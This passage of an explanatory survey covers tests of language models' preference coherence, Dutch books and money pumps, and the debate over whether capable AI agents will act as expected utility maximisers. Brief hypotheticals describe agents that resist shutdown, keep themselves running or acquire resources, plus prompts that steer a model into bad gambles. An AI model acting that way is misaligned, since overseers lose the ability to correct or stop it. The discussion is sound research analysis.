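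A curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps up, so the pass rates understate how consistent the models are in any single comparison. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, the full model's 58.6% pass rate would mean that about 9% of its steps were dips.

A model can pick A⁺ over B less often than it picks A over B without its usual choices forming a cycle. Suppose it always picks A⁺ over A, picks A over B 90% of the time, and picks A⁺ over B 85% of the time. These choices violate the mixture model, because 1 + 0.9 − 0.85 is more than 1. But they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, because the model still usually picks A⁺ over B. Its usual choices would form a cycle only if it picked A⁺ over B less than half the time.

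Some reversals could also come from a preferential gap. A model that can't rank B against either A or A⁺ still has to pick when a researcher forces a choice, and it might pick A over B and then B over A⁺ without having a preference in either case. A model that always picked the first option listed would pass the test on every curve, because it would pick each step exactly half the time. The researchers also measured whether a model's choices rose with the steps overall, which would detect such a model.

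The two results may be compatible, because a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still be unreliable about whether a small improvement makes one option better than a third.

### Choices between gambles and investments

Gambles are easier to vary precisely than statements about the world. Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's preferences. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step, the chance rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents. Someone who ignored such small differences in the odds would choose the bigger prize between any two neighbouring gambles. But they might prefer the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, which would complete a cycle like that of Mr. S. and his job offers.

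The researchers wrote each question in six formats, for example with the chance as a fraction or a percentage, and collected 60,000 choices. They ran 600 tests, covering both of their transitivity conditions for every combination of model, set and format, and found only 11 violations. All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions.

This is weaker evidence of coherence than it appears. Some of the base models, which Meta had not tuned in this way, gave unusable replies, so the researchers restricted every model to a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word), which left no room for reasoning. A base model that picked at random would also satisfy both conditions, so the lack of violations doesn't show that the base models had any stable preferences.

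Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They described investments by expected return and risk, and had each model choose one. Where they could see inside a model, they read its preferences from its logits, the scores that it gives to every possible next token. The odds of picking A over B depend on the difference between the two logits and on a setting called temperature, τ:

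P(A) / P(B) = exp( (u(A) − u(B)) / τ )

One question is therefore enough to measure how strongly the model favours A. For models with hidden logits, the researchers estimated the same quantities from repeated answers.

The logits rank the options within a single question, so preferences could form a cycle only across questions. The model calculates new logits for each question, and its score for A may depend on whether the alternative is B or C. The models' choices were still perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also avoided investments that were worse on both return and risk.

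The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change the value the model gave it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. The order of the model's preferences was relatively stable, so these effects changed its choices only when two options were nearly tied. A trader who controlled the list could probably exploit those near ties, but only for small fees.

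Buchanan and Foster also measured completeness, but in their study it means the probability that the model gives one of the answers on offer. A model could score perfectly even if it had no ranking of the investments, because the format gives it no way to indicate this.

GPT-3.5 seemed to do even better in an older study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023), which had it divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. On that measure, the model could have saved only about 0.3% of its budget. But the test was small, and such results may not hold in every role. According to Andrews, a 2025 paper by Wen found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially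 reduced its compliance with GARP.

### Reasoning and emotional prompts

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote choice problems to test all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher, across several model families and sizes. The researchers think there is no sound basis for using models without reasoning in economic settings, because those models often fail even basic requirements of rationality. An earlier review, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), similarly reports that models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step, but that without reasoning their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on probabilities at all.

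One reason may be that a reasoning model calculates the expected value of each option and picks the highest. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, choices between a sure amount and a gamble. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value became higher. A model that applies the same formula to every pair can't have cyclic preferences among those options.

The formula doesn't help when the odds are unknown. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds, although the prompt was meant to favour neither. If it preferred the known odds whichever side of the unknown bet it was offered, its choices would fit the Ellsberg pattern, which a trader can exploit with a coin flip.

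The same model's choices changed greatly with its instructions. When the prompt told it to be fearful, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt told it to be angry, it accepted some gambles with negative expected value. Inducing emotions by altering the model's internal activations had smaller and less reliable effects. Both methods slightly lowered the model's score on the axioms. A trader who could write part of the prompt might gain much more than that small drop suggests, by buying good gambles from the model when it is fearful and selling it bad ones when it is angry.

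### From inconsistent answers to actual losses

The experiments described so far only recorded models' answers. No model held anything, paid a fee or ended up with less than it started with.

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed, as Andrews describes it, that traders can exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive rankings with money pumps. They also proposed a repair that corrects a model's outputs after it has produced them.

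A money pump built from a model's answers is a series of trades that those answers commit it to, but the model loses money only if it accepts the trades when offered them. It might answer differently when the question includes a fee, when it already holds one of the options, or when it can see the earlier trades. Some claims that a model is exploitable are made without offering it the trades. For example, *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT was subject to Dutch books because it failed to recognise that differently worded statements meant the same thing.

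Dutch books also raise the question of whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition. In a separate session, they gave the same model the same case and asked it to choose a diagnosis or abstain.

If the model acts on the probability it states, then among patients given the same probability, knowing who is really ill shouldn't help predict its choice. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of illness both to a group of patients who are ill and to a group who aren't, but diagnoses the illness more often in the first group. It must be using information that it left out of its stated probability. The researchers also checked whether the model became steadily more likely to diagnose the illness as its stated probability rose.

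A model could pass the first check by stating random probabilities and choosing at random, so passing proves little. If a model fails, no rational agent could both hold its stated beliefs and make its choices. Andrews reports that the team found such failures. A Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities may therefore not work if the model bets according to something else, and a model whose stated probabilities are coherent may still accept bets that guarantee a loss.

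### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that testers are bound to find incoherence, because of how language models choose their words. His argument has five premises:

1. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. It outputs either the likeliest word or a random draw from these probabilities.
3. Its probabilities for related questions fit together. For example, the chance that it answers "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the chance that it answers "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence and considers it a requirement of ideal rationality.
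4. The model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several answers.
5. The user asks each question in a separate session.

Suppose the model's probabilities for choices among A, B and C reflect four possible rankings:

| Ranking | Probability | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 40% | A | B | A |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 20% | B | B | C |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 20% | A | C | C |
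| C ≻ B ≻ A | 20% | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (60%) | B (60%) | C (60%) |

Each ranking is transitive, but the model's most likely answers form a cycle. Condorcet's majority votes form a cycle in the same way, with voters in place of probabilities. If the model would also pay a small amount for each option it picks, a trader can use the simple money pump on it.

Goldstein gets a Dutch book in the same way. Let A and B be events that can't both happen, and suppose the model is unsure which of three probability functions is right:

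| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Function 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Function 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When a trader asks the model for its fair price for a $100 ticket on each event, the model gives its most likely answers. It buys the tickets on A and B for $30 and $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40.

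Goldstein thinks the problem is that choosing the most likely description of an action is a different task from choosing the action with the highest expected value, a difference that more computing power wouldn't remove.

The examples are correct, but the premises don't guarantee a cycle. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answers all follow it. Even if no ranking has a majority, the rankings may be too similar to produce a cycle. For example, if the model gives 40% to A ≻ B ≻ C, 30% to B ≻ A ≻ C and 30% to B ≻ C ≻ A, its most likely answers give the consistent ranking B ≻ A ≻ C. Goldstein acknowledges that how incoherent models are depends on how uncertain they are and on whether their possible rankings largely agree.

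He thinks the problem is worse for models that draw their answers at random, because any two rankings are then enough for a cycle. But A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A ≻ C both put C last, so they can't combine into a cycle of three. A trader can still profit from a model that switches between those two rankings by offering to swap B for A at a fee until the model accepts, then doing the same in the other direction.

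The uncertainty premise is also open to question. Goldstein argues that training rewards models for matching the variety of human text and penalises extreme predictions, but this describes only the first stage of training. As he notes, developers usually then train models to give the answers users prefer, and this can make a model more certain of what to say.

Real models often violate the third premise instead, by giving different answers to questions that mean the same thing but are worded differently. One of the three Dutch-book checks in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a model gives an event the same probability when its description changes. A trader can exploit this kind of incoherence too, but predicting the next word doesn't inevitably produce it.

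### Whether memory, reasoning or a fixed rule escapes the argument

Goldstein considers three responses, the most important being that a model can see its earlier answers within a conversation. If it has chosen A over B and B over C, it can take these choices into account and choose A over C. He accepts that the model's choices could then, in principle, be coherent. He suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, with preferences that develop as it answers, and compares this to resolute choice. That agent would end with the conversation, and another conversation with the same model may produce different preferences.

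This makes the argument much less relevant to an agent that keeps a record of its trades. It still applies to a company that runs many separate sessions of the same model, because a trader could sell a contract to one session and buy it back from another.

Another response is that a model might have coherent beliefs and desires hidden inside it. Goldstein replies that beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to cause coherent actions, and that the model's outputs are incoherent whatever is inside it. A trader trying to exploit the model would deal only with those outputs.

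The third response gives up either semantic coherence or uncertainty. The model could treat its answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?" as primary and derive its answer to "A or C?" from them. Goldstein leaves open whether this could work for a whole language. He expects it to make the model worse at predicting text, which training would discourage. For example, if people in the training data often choose C over A, a model that always answers A will predict them badly.

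Reasoning before answering leaves all the premises true, because the model still draws each word from a distribution and may reason differently in each session. But it can greatly reduce the uncertainty. A model that correctly calculates the expected value of every option will reach the same ranking each time, so nearly all the probability will be on that ranking. Reasoning should help less when no calculation settles the choice, as when the outcomes can't be measured on a common scale. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, reasoning reduced the reversals but left many in place, which fits this explanation.

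A fixed choice rule outside the model can avoid the argument completely. For example, ordinary software could ask the model each question many times and report the average price instead of the most likely one. In the Dutch-book example, the averages are 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent because 21 and 25 add up to 46. Goldstein notes that a person unsure about the objective chances would average this way. The method relies on his assumption that the answers to all three questions come from the same underlying view. If they don't, the averages can still be incoherent.

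The same approach works for preferences. The software can record how often the model picks each option over the others and rank the options by their average win rate. In Goldstein's example, A beats B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an average of 50%, and B and C also average 50%. The agent treats the three as tied, so it has no reason to pay for a swap. If a single winner is needed, the software can answer every question from the most likely ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C.

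Goldstein's conclusion is about models whose choices come directly from their word probabilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that applies a rule between the two. As an AI safety measure, he suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them, even if the systems knew what was happening, and that short conversations would help keep the systems exploitable. But a system that kept its own records or used a fixed ranking could avoid these pumps.

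### Repairs to language models' preferences

Developers can correct a model's answers or retrain the model. Correcting the answers is simpler, and Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper took this approach. To correct a preference cycle, developers could reverse the choice in the cycle that the model makes least reliably. This protects the agent only if every offer is checked against the corrected ranking, and the ranking needs updating whenever a new option appears.

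Retraining can also change preferences precisely. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched each target. A company could use this to make a purchasing agent as cautious as the company itself. But matching a risk target doesn't show that a model's choices would stay the same if someone reordered the options.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders as a training signal to make models more consistent. Developers would have to reward more than the pass rate, since a model could reach 100% by always picking the first option. Training for other goals might also improve consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made the forecasts contradict each other less.

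## Whether exploitability shows that capable AI agents will be coherent

Developers can deliberately make a model's choices more consistent. Some writers on AI go further and predict that any sufficiently capable agent will be coherent, because incoherent agents lose money. Whether these losses support that prediction depends partly on what is wrong with being exploitable.

### Whether the loss is a harm or a symptom

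One view is that the loss itself is the problem, so an agent should avoid preferences that allow it. This argument works only if exploitative traders are likely to turn up, the agent cares about what they take, and it has no easier way to protect itself than changing its preferences.

Another view is that the loss is a symptom of a conflict among the agent's own evaluations, which would exist even without traders. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes his remark that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. For Lewis, an agent open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. The agent that gave a 60% chance to an outage and 60% to no outage fits this description, since it valued a certain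 dollar at $1.20.

The conflict is harder to find in a preference cycle, because the purchasing agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A never gives two different answers about the same pair of contracts. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that a single choice from all three contracts reveals the fault without any trades, because the agent prefers another contract to whichever one it takes. Davidson and colleagues had noted this earlier.

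Levy replies, much as Rabinowicz does for benign cycles, that an agent's preferences between pairs of options needn't determine what it prefers among three. Gustafsson had answered a similar objection by stipulating that the agent has to pick something. But this establishes only what the agent chooses. To say that it prefers another contract to the one it chose, Gustafsson has to rely on the pairwise preferences again, and whether they still apply when there are three options is what is in dispute.

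Levy thinks this is true even when the preferences really are cyclic. He concludes that neither the series of trades nor the single choice shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. A trader who offers two contracts at a time can still exploit an agent that decides on each one separately.

### From an attitude to a trade

Both views assume that an agent's preferences or probabilities lead it to trade in a certain way. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues that no version of this assumption makes the argument work. In its main example, Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He buys a ticket for £50 that pays £100 if she is both, and sells a ticket for £40 that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. He loses at least £10 whatever is true of Sarah.

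To blame his beliefs for the loss, we need to say how they are connected to the bets:

| Proposed link | Objection |
|---|---|
| Anyone with the belief must take the bet | Beliefs also affect feelings, hopes and plans, so someone could have the belief and still refuse |
| Anyone with the belief will very probably take the bet | The loss may be rare, and the fault may lie in how the person acts on the belief |
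| Rationality requires or permits the bet | If the beliefs are irrational, rationality requires Joachim to correct them before betting |
| The belief gives some reason to take the bet | Perfectly good beliefs can also give reasons for trades that lose money together |

Suppose, for example, that someone gives a probability of 1/1,001 to each of 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. These probabilities don't add up to one, so a trader can profit by betting on all of them. But if each belief independently has a 99% chance of leading the person to accept the matching bet, the trader will get all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 attempts.

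The last objection has a simpler example. A car might be two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and have done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. Someone who acted on each belief separately would lose £4,500, yet it isn't irrational to hold both.

These objections are stronger for people than for software. If ordinary code places an order whenever the comparison layer ranks a new contract above the current one, the system is designed to turn preferences into trades. It may still be unclear which part is at fault, since the company could correct either the comparison layer or the code that acts on its outputs, but this doesn't matter for a prediction about AI agents. If a conflict among an agent's evaluations never causes a loss, its developers have little commercial reason to remove it. The prediction therefore depends on the loss being a real harm, even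 if philosophers are right to treat it as a symptom of incoherence.

### The argument about capable agents

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the prediction in papers from 2007 and 2008. He claimed that a system whose preferences don't fit a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed the idea in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asks why an AI would care about a formalism that academics happen to like, and answers that an agent whose preferences don't fit it will defeat its own aims.

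Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, puts the argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is exploitable.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not be exploitable.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

The conclusion concerns only the agents' behaviour, not how they work inside.

Many writers go on to claim that expected utility maximisers will pursue goals in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. This claim needs a separate argument, because an agent could maximise expected utility without wanting anything that makes it dangerous.

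### What the theorems say

Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise. Writers on AI safety had often referred to "coherence theorems" as if one did, so he went through the results they cited:

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't give premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fit expected utility | Doesn't mention losses |
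| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy other sets of axioms also fit expected utility | Don't mention losses |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Doesn't mention losses or preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent probabilities allow a sure loss | Don't restrict preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

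The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose a backup plan without knowing whether there will be an outage:

| Plan | Score if there is an outage | Score if there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full backup | 10 | 0 |
| Partial backup | 6 | 6 |
| No backup | 0 | 10 |
| Outdated backup | 4 | 5 |

Outdated backup is dominated, because partial backup does better whether or not there is an outage. Of the other plans, full backup has the highest expected score if the probability of an outage is at least 60%, no backup if it is at most 40%, and partial backup in between. An agent that avoids dominated plans therefore acts as if it assigned a probability to the outage and maximised its expected score.

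The agent may also need to choose at random. Suppose partial backup scored only 4 whether or not there was an outage. It would not be the best plan at any probability of an outage, although neither full backup nor no backup would dominate it. But a coin flip between full backup and no backup would dominate it, because the coin flip would have an expected score of 5 in both cases.

The example starts with a score for every result, but an agent has such scores only if it can already rank the results consistently. The theorem supports a conclusion about the agent's probabilities, but it assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove about its preferences. Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's own derivation, which leaves out completeness and continuity.

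### Replies to Thornley

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has conditions and that a plain-English summary will usually leave some out. He also offered his own small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every swap between two states of the world. If the agent would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, and no loop of swaps loses it money overall, then it must demand payment to go from Z back to X.

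Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. Shah had already noted that it assumes completeness, since the agent has an amount for every swap. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether leaving out the conditions matters. Thornley thinks it does, because completeness and transitivity are much of what the argument was meant to establish.

Another reply combines two money pumps with the complete class theorem in an attempt to supply the missing theorem. A trader can pump any agent whose preferences form a cycle. If an agent leaves two options unranked, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle, because the agent has no preference against either swap. But Petersen's theorems show that an agent with such preferential gaps can refuse swaps that would leave it worse off.

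This problem also affects the arguments for other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. Without that assumption, a trader can still exploit an agent whose preferences form a strict cycle, but strict cycles are only one way to violate transitivity.

Some critics thought Thornley was attacking a definition of "coherence theorem" that nobody had to accept. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some respect to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. One compared his claim to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting on the grounds that their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley doesn't deny that such results exist, but he says that none of them supplies the first premise, and the replies don't show otherwise.

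Yudkowsky's broader case rests on many results, which he describes as spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure, and he says that no rival to expected utility has comparable support. But most of these results aren't independent, because they share an assumption. The theorems about preferences assume that the agent can always compare its options, and the standard results about belief assume that it assigns a single number to each claim. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about an agent that can't compare some options or doesn't assign a single number to some claims.

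### Undominated choices that maximise nothing

An agent with complete preferences might also avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. In a game from *Let's look for coherence theorems*, the agent can refuse to play or pick any whole number. It gets a bad result if its number matches a hidden one and a good result otherwise. Refusing gives a result in between.

Refusing isn't dominated, because every number the agent could pick would lose in one case. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility either. Let the utilities be 0 for refusing, g for winning and −l for losing. If the hidden number is n with probability pₙ, picking n has an expected utility of:

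(1 − pₙ)g − pₙl

This is positive whenever pₙ is less than g/(g + l). The probabilities of all the numbers can't add up to more than 1, so at least one number must have a probability below that threshold. Whatever the agent's probabilities and utilities, there is therefore a number it should pick rather than refuse.

The example relies on there being infinitely many numbers. With only ten equally likely numbers, refusing does maximise expected utility if losing is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The example also relies on the agent not being allowed to pick at random. An agent that chose at random from a million numbers would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing, whatever the hidden number was. Only an agent that rejected any chance of losing, however small, would still refuse, and that agent would violate continuity.

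Continuity is also the axiom that leads Bales to reject the first premise, since Gustafsson has no true money pump for it. Bales suspects, unlike Thornley, that the pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He considers three ways to repair the argument:

- **Assume that capable agents will also avoid near-exploitation**, such as paying a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small risk. Bales doubts this. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler who promised infinite value for £100 wouldn't necessarily succeed, because the AI would ask whether he was lying and whether it could use the £100 better elsewhere.
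- **Drop continuity**. Mathematicians have models of agents that violate it, and even of agents that violate both continuity and completeness, but such loose models may predict very little.
- **Keep continuity as a simplification**. Bales takes this seriously, as long as people who use the model remember that they assumed it.

### Whether capable agents will avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that people will work hard to make AI agents competent. Developers will improve the agents, customers and investors will favour the ones that perform best, and AI systems will help to train their successors. If being exploitable makes an agent less competent, this work should also make agents less exploitable. Omohundro's version of the argument relied on AI systems rewriting their own code to remove vulnerabilities, but Bales isn't sure that they would.

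Bales accepts that the effort would have some effect but doubts it would remove every vulnerability. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the purchasing agent's three criteria. Democracies also compete with other states, yet each new government may reverse its predecessor's preferences. Either the resulting losses are small or the benefits of deciding in these ways outweigh them.

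A board can also refuse to reopen a question it has settled, which protects it in the same way as keeping to a plan. Its survival therefore shows that competition doesn't always eliminate cyclic preferences, but not that a board could survive large losses.

Greater intelligence might make coherence harder. Bales cites observations that many animals come close to satisfying axioms that people violate. An agent that sees finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He considers this suggestive at most. Tests of language models also give mixed results, though in them reasoning improves consistency more reliably than increasing model size does.

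### Possible traders and actual traders

Gustafsson's argument about rationality requires only that a trader could exploit the agent, but Bales points out that an agent gains nothing in practice from being immune to offers nobody will make. To exploit an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the options. If an AI has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

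Learning an agent's preferences may be easier when the agent is software. Anyone who can query the same model can test its choices before making an offer, and a money pump that works on one copy may work on thousands. Bales leaves open whether access to an AI's source code would make exploitation more likely. An agent can also lose money without any trader if ordinary events happen to present it with a losing series of choices. To avoid those losses, however, it only needs to be immune to the series that are likely to arise.

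Competition can also protect an incoherent agent. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) studies competitive markets in which consumers may have unusual preferences and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with. The result requires preferences that are separable over time, so it doesn't cover every kind of inconsistency.

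The purchasing agent's fees show how competition could do this. If one trader charges $1 for a swap that costs almost nothing to arrange, a rival can offer it for 50 cents, and others can undercut the rival. The agent may still go round its cycle, but the fees shrink towards the cost of arranging the swaps. This wouldn't happen if the agent's software let it deal with only one provider. Competition therefore weakens the second premise more for agents that trade in open markets than for those tied to a single platform.

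Coherence also does not make an agent safe from exploitation. Bales notes that people usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats, economic power or better information, and all of these work on expected utility maximisers. Someone determined to take an agent's money can use one of these methods if they cannot exploit its preferences.

### The costs of being coherent

Developers who spend effort on making an agent's preferences coherent can't spend that effort elsewhere. Bales suggests that they might protect the agent's money better by teaching it to understand financial markets.

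When an agent describes the world in enough detail, calculating exactly which action has the highest expected utility is also computationally intractable, meaning that it would take an impractical amount of time. Some researchers argue that the same applies to agents that merely act as if they had done the calculation, because they must have solved the problem somehow. Bales thinks this conclusion is too strong. An agent can give up some detail by using a coarser description of the world, or some accuracy by using a method that usually comes close to the best action.

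He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. But he thinks a weaker version of the second premise is plausible, namely that making agents capable will push them towards being unexploitable, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, a purchasing agent that compares cloud contracts every day might become very consistent about contracts while remaining inconsistent about holidays.

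For this version we need to know whether an agent that is only slightly exploitable is also nearly coherent. The largest sure profit from a Dutch book measures how incoherent an agent's probabilities are, and Lanier and colleagues' total money pump is a similar measure for purchases, but neither covers preferences in general. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every sure loss and still be far from having a complete ranking.

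### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that AI agents still face some pressure to become coherent, even if coherence arguments don't guarantee that they will. The pressure could come from developers, competition or the agent itself.

Katja Grace has questioned whether an exploitable agent has any reason to change its preferences. An agent that trades around a preference cycle loses money, which it dislikes, but it also likes every trade. From its own point of view, the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements, so it is unclear why the agent should change its preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

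She illustrates the problem with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer after two trades that it considers fair. It could also sell for $2 and buy for $1, and end up a dollar richer. By repeating these trades, it can reach any amount of money without making a trade it considers bad. If it values everything it can reach this way equally, it is indifferent between being rich and being poor, and so has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

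Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and that people appear to become more coherent over time. She suspects that an agent's incoherence might sometimes affect only some of its preferences. The argument also assumes that indifference carries over from one trade to the next. An agent that rejected this could say that it prefers having more money, and that its two prices for apples are a mistake. Most agents that handle money for someone else would be able to say this, because their instructions make it clear that losing money is bad.

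Bales describes a related problem for an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could make its successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as paying for a worse outcome, since it prefers C to A. An incoherent AI might therefore have a reason to leave its successor incoherent too.

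A human developer doesn't have this problem, because the company that owns the purchasing agent can judge its losses by its own accounts, whatever the agent thinks of each swap. If the pressure towards coherence comes mostly from people and markets, it will be strongest where losses are visible, and it will push the agent towards what the company wants to protect. A preference cycle among outcomes that cost the company nothing could last indefinitely.

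### From coherence to goals

Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Shah therefore objected in 2018 that even if capable agents did act as expected utility maximisers, we might learn nothing from this about how they would behave.

Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but we can also say that it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. More generally, we can assign a utility of 1 to each action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other action. Any behaviour, including standing still forever, then counts as maximising expected utility.

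If every agent is an expected utility maximiser in this sense, none is exploitable by its own standards, and the first two premises are true but predict nothing. We can derive predictions from them only if we specify which outcomes count. A common reply to Shah is that coherence arguments are informative once we specify a resource or result that the agent cares about. Many systems waste money or energy, even if we can invent a utility function under which the waste is optimal.

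This reply justifies using the trader test, but not predicting dangerous goals. If we assume that a purchasing agent cares about its budget, a money pump shows that the agent is bad at protecting it. But because the argument assumes that the agent has this aim, it can't also prove that it does. Shah holds that anyone worried about dangerous AI has to argue separately that the AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently act to bring about certain outcomes. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but that they aren't based on coherence.

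Grace wrote her 2021 essay in answer to this objection. One way to connect the two positions is to consider an agent that already has aims but pursues them inconsistently. Suppose it sometimes buys computing power and sometimes sells the same computing power for less. If developers remove these reversals, the agent will accumulate computing power more effectively and look more goal-directed. Pressure towards coherence would then strengthen the agent's existing goals, but it would not explain where they came from.

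Bales thinks the argument can be useful if we have independent evidence about an AI's utility function. We might get this evidence by extrapolating from how current training methods work, or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. For example, an agent that gained one unit of utility for every game of chess it won, anywhere and at any time, would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running so that it could win more games. We would also need evidence about the agent's probabilities, since strange enough beliefs can rationalise any behaviour too.

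He then asks whether such knowledge of an AI's goals would be more informative than the expected utility model. He recommends using several models together, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness, and treating each as limited evidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether agents should maximise expected utility

Developers might want to build agents that satisfy the axioms even if capable agents don't have to. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue against treating expected utility theory as the standard for either people or AI systems. They draw on arguments that rational agents needn't comply with the theory, and add that it doesn't include criteria for acceptable preferences. They also think that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale, so a single utility function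 would misrepresent them.

The stricter purchasing agent leaves A and B unranked because one is more reliable and the other is faster. Its developers could complete its preferences by setting a price on each hour of downtime and each second of delay, but the agent might then be enforcing a trade-off that the company never decided on. It could instead report that it has no ranking and ask a manager to choose.

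Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Those standards could still include coherence. For example, a company may reasonably require that its purchasing agent never pay a series of fees to get back the contract it started with, and a tester can check this by offering the agent those trades. The agent can meet this requirement without ranking every pair of contracts.
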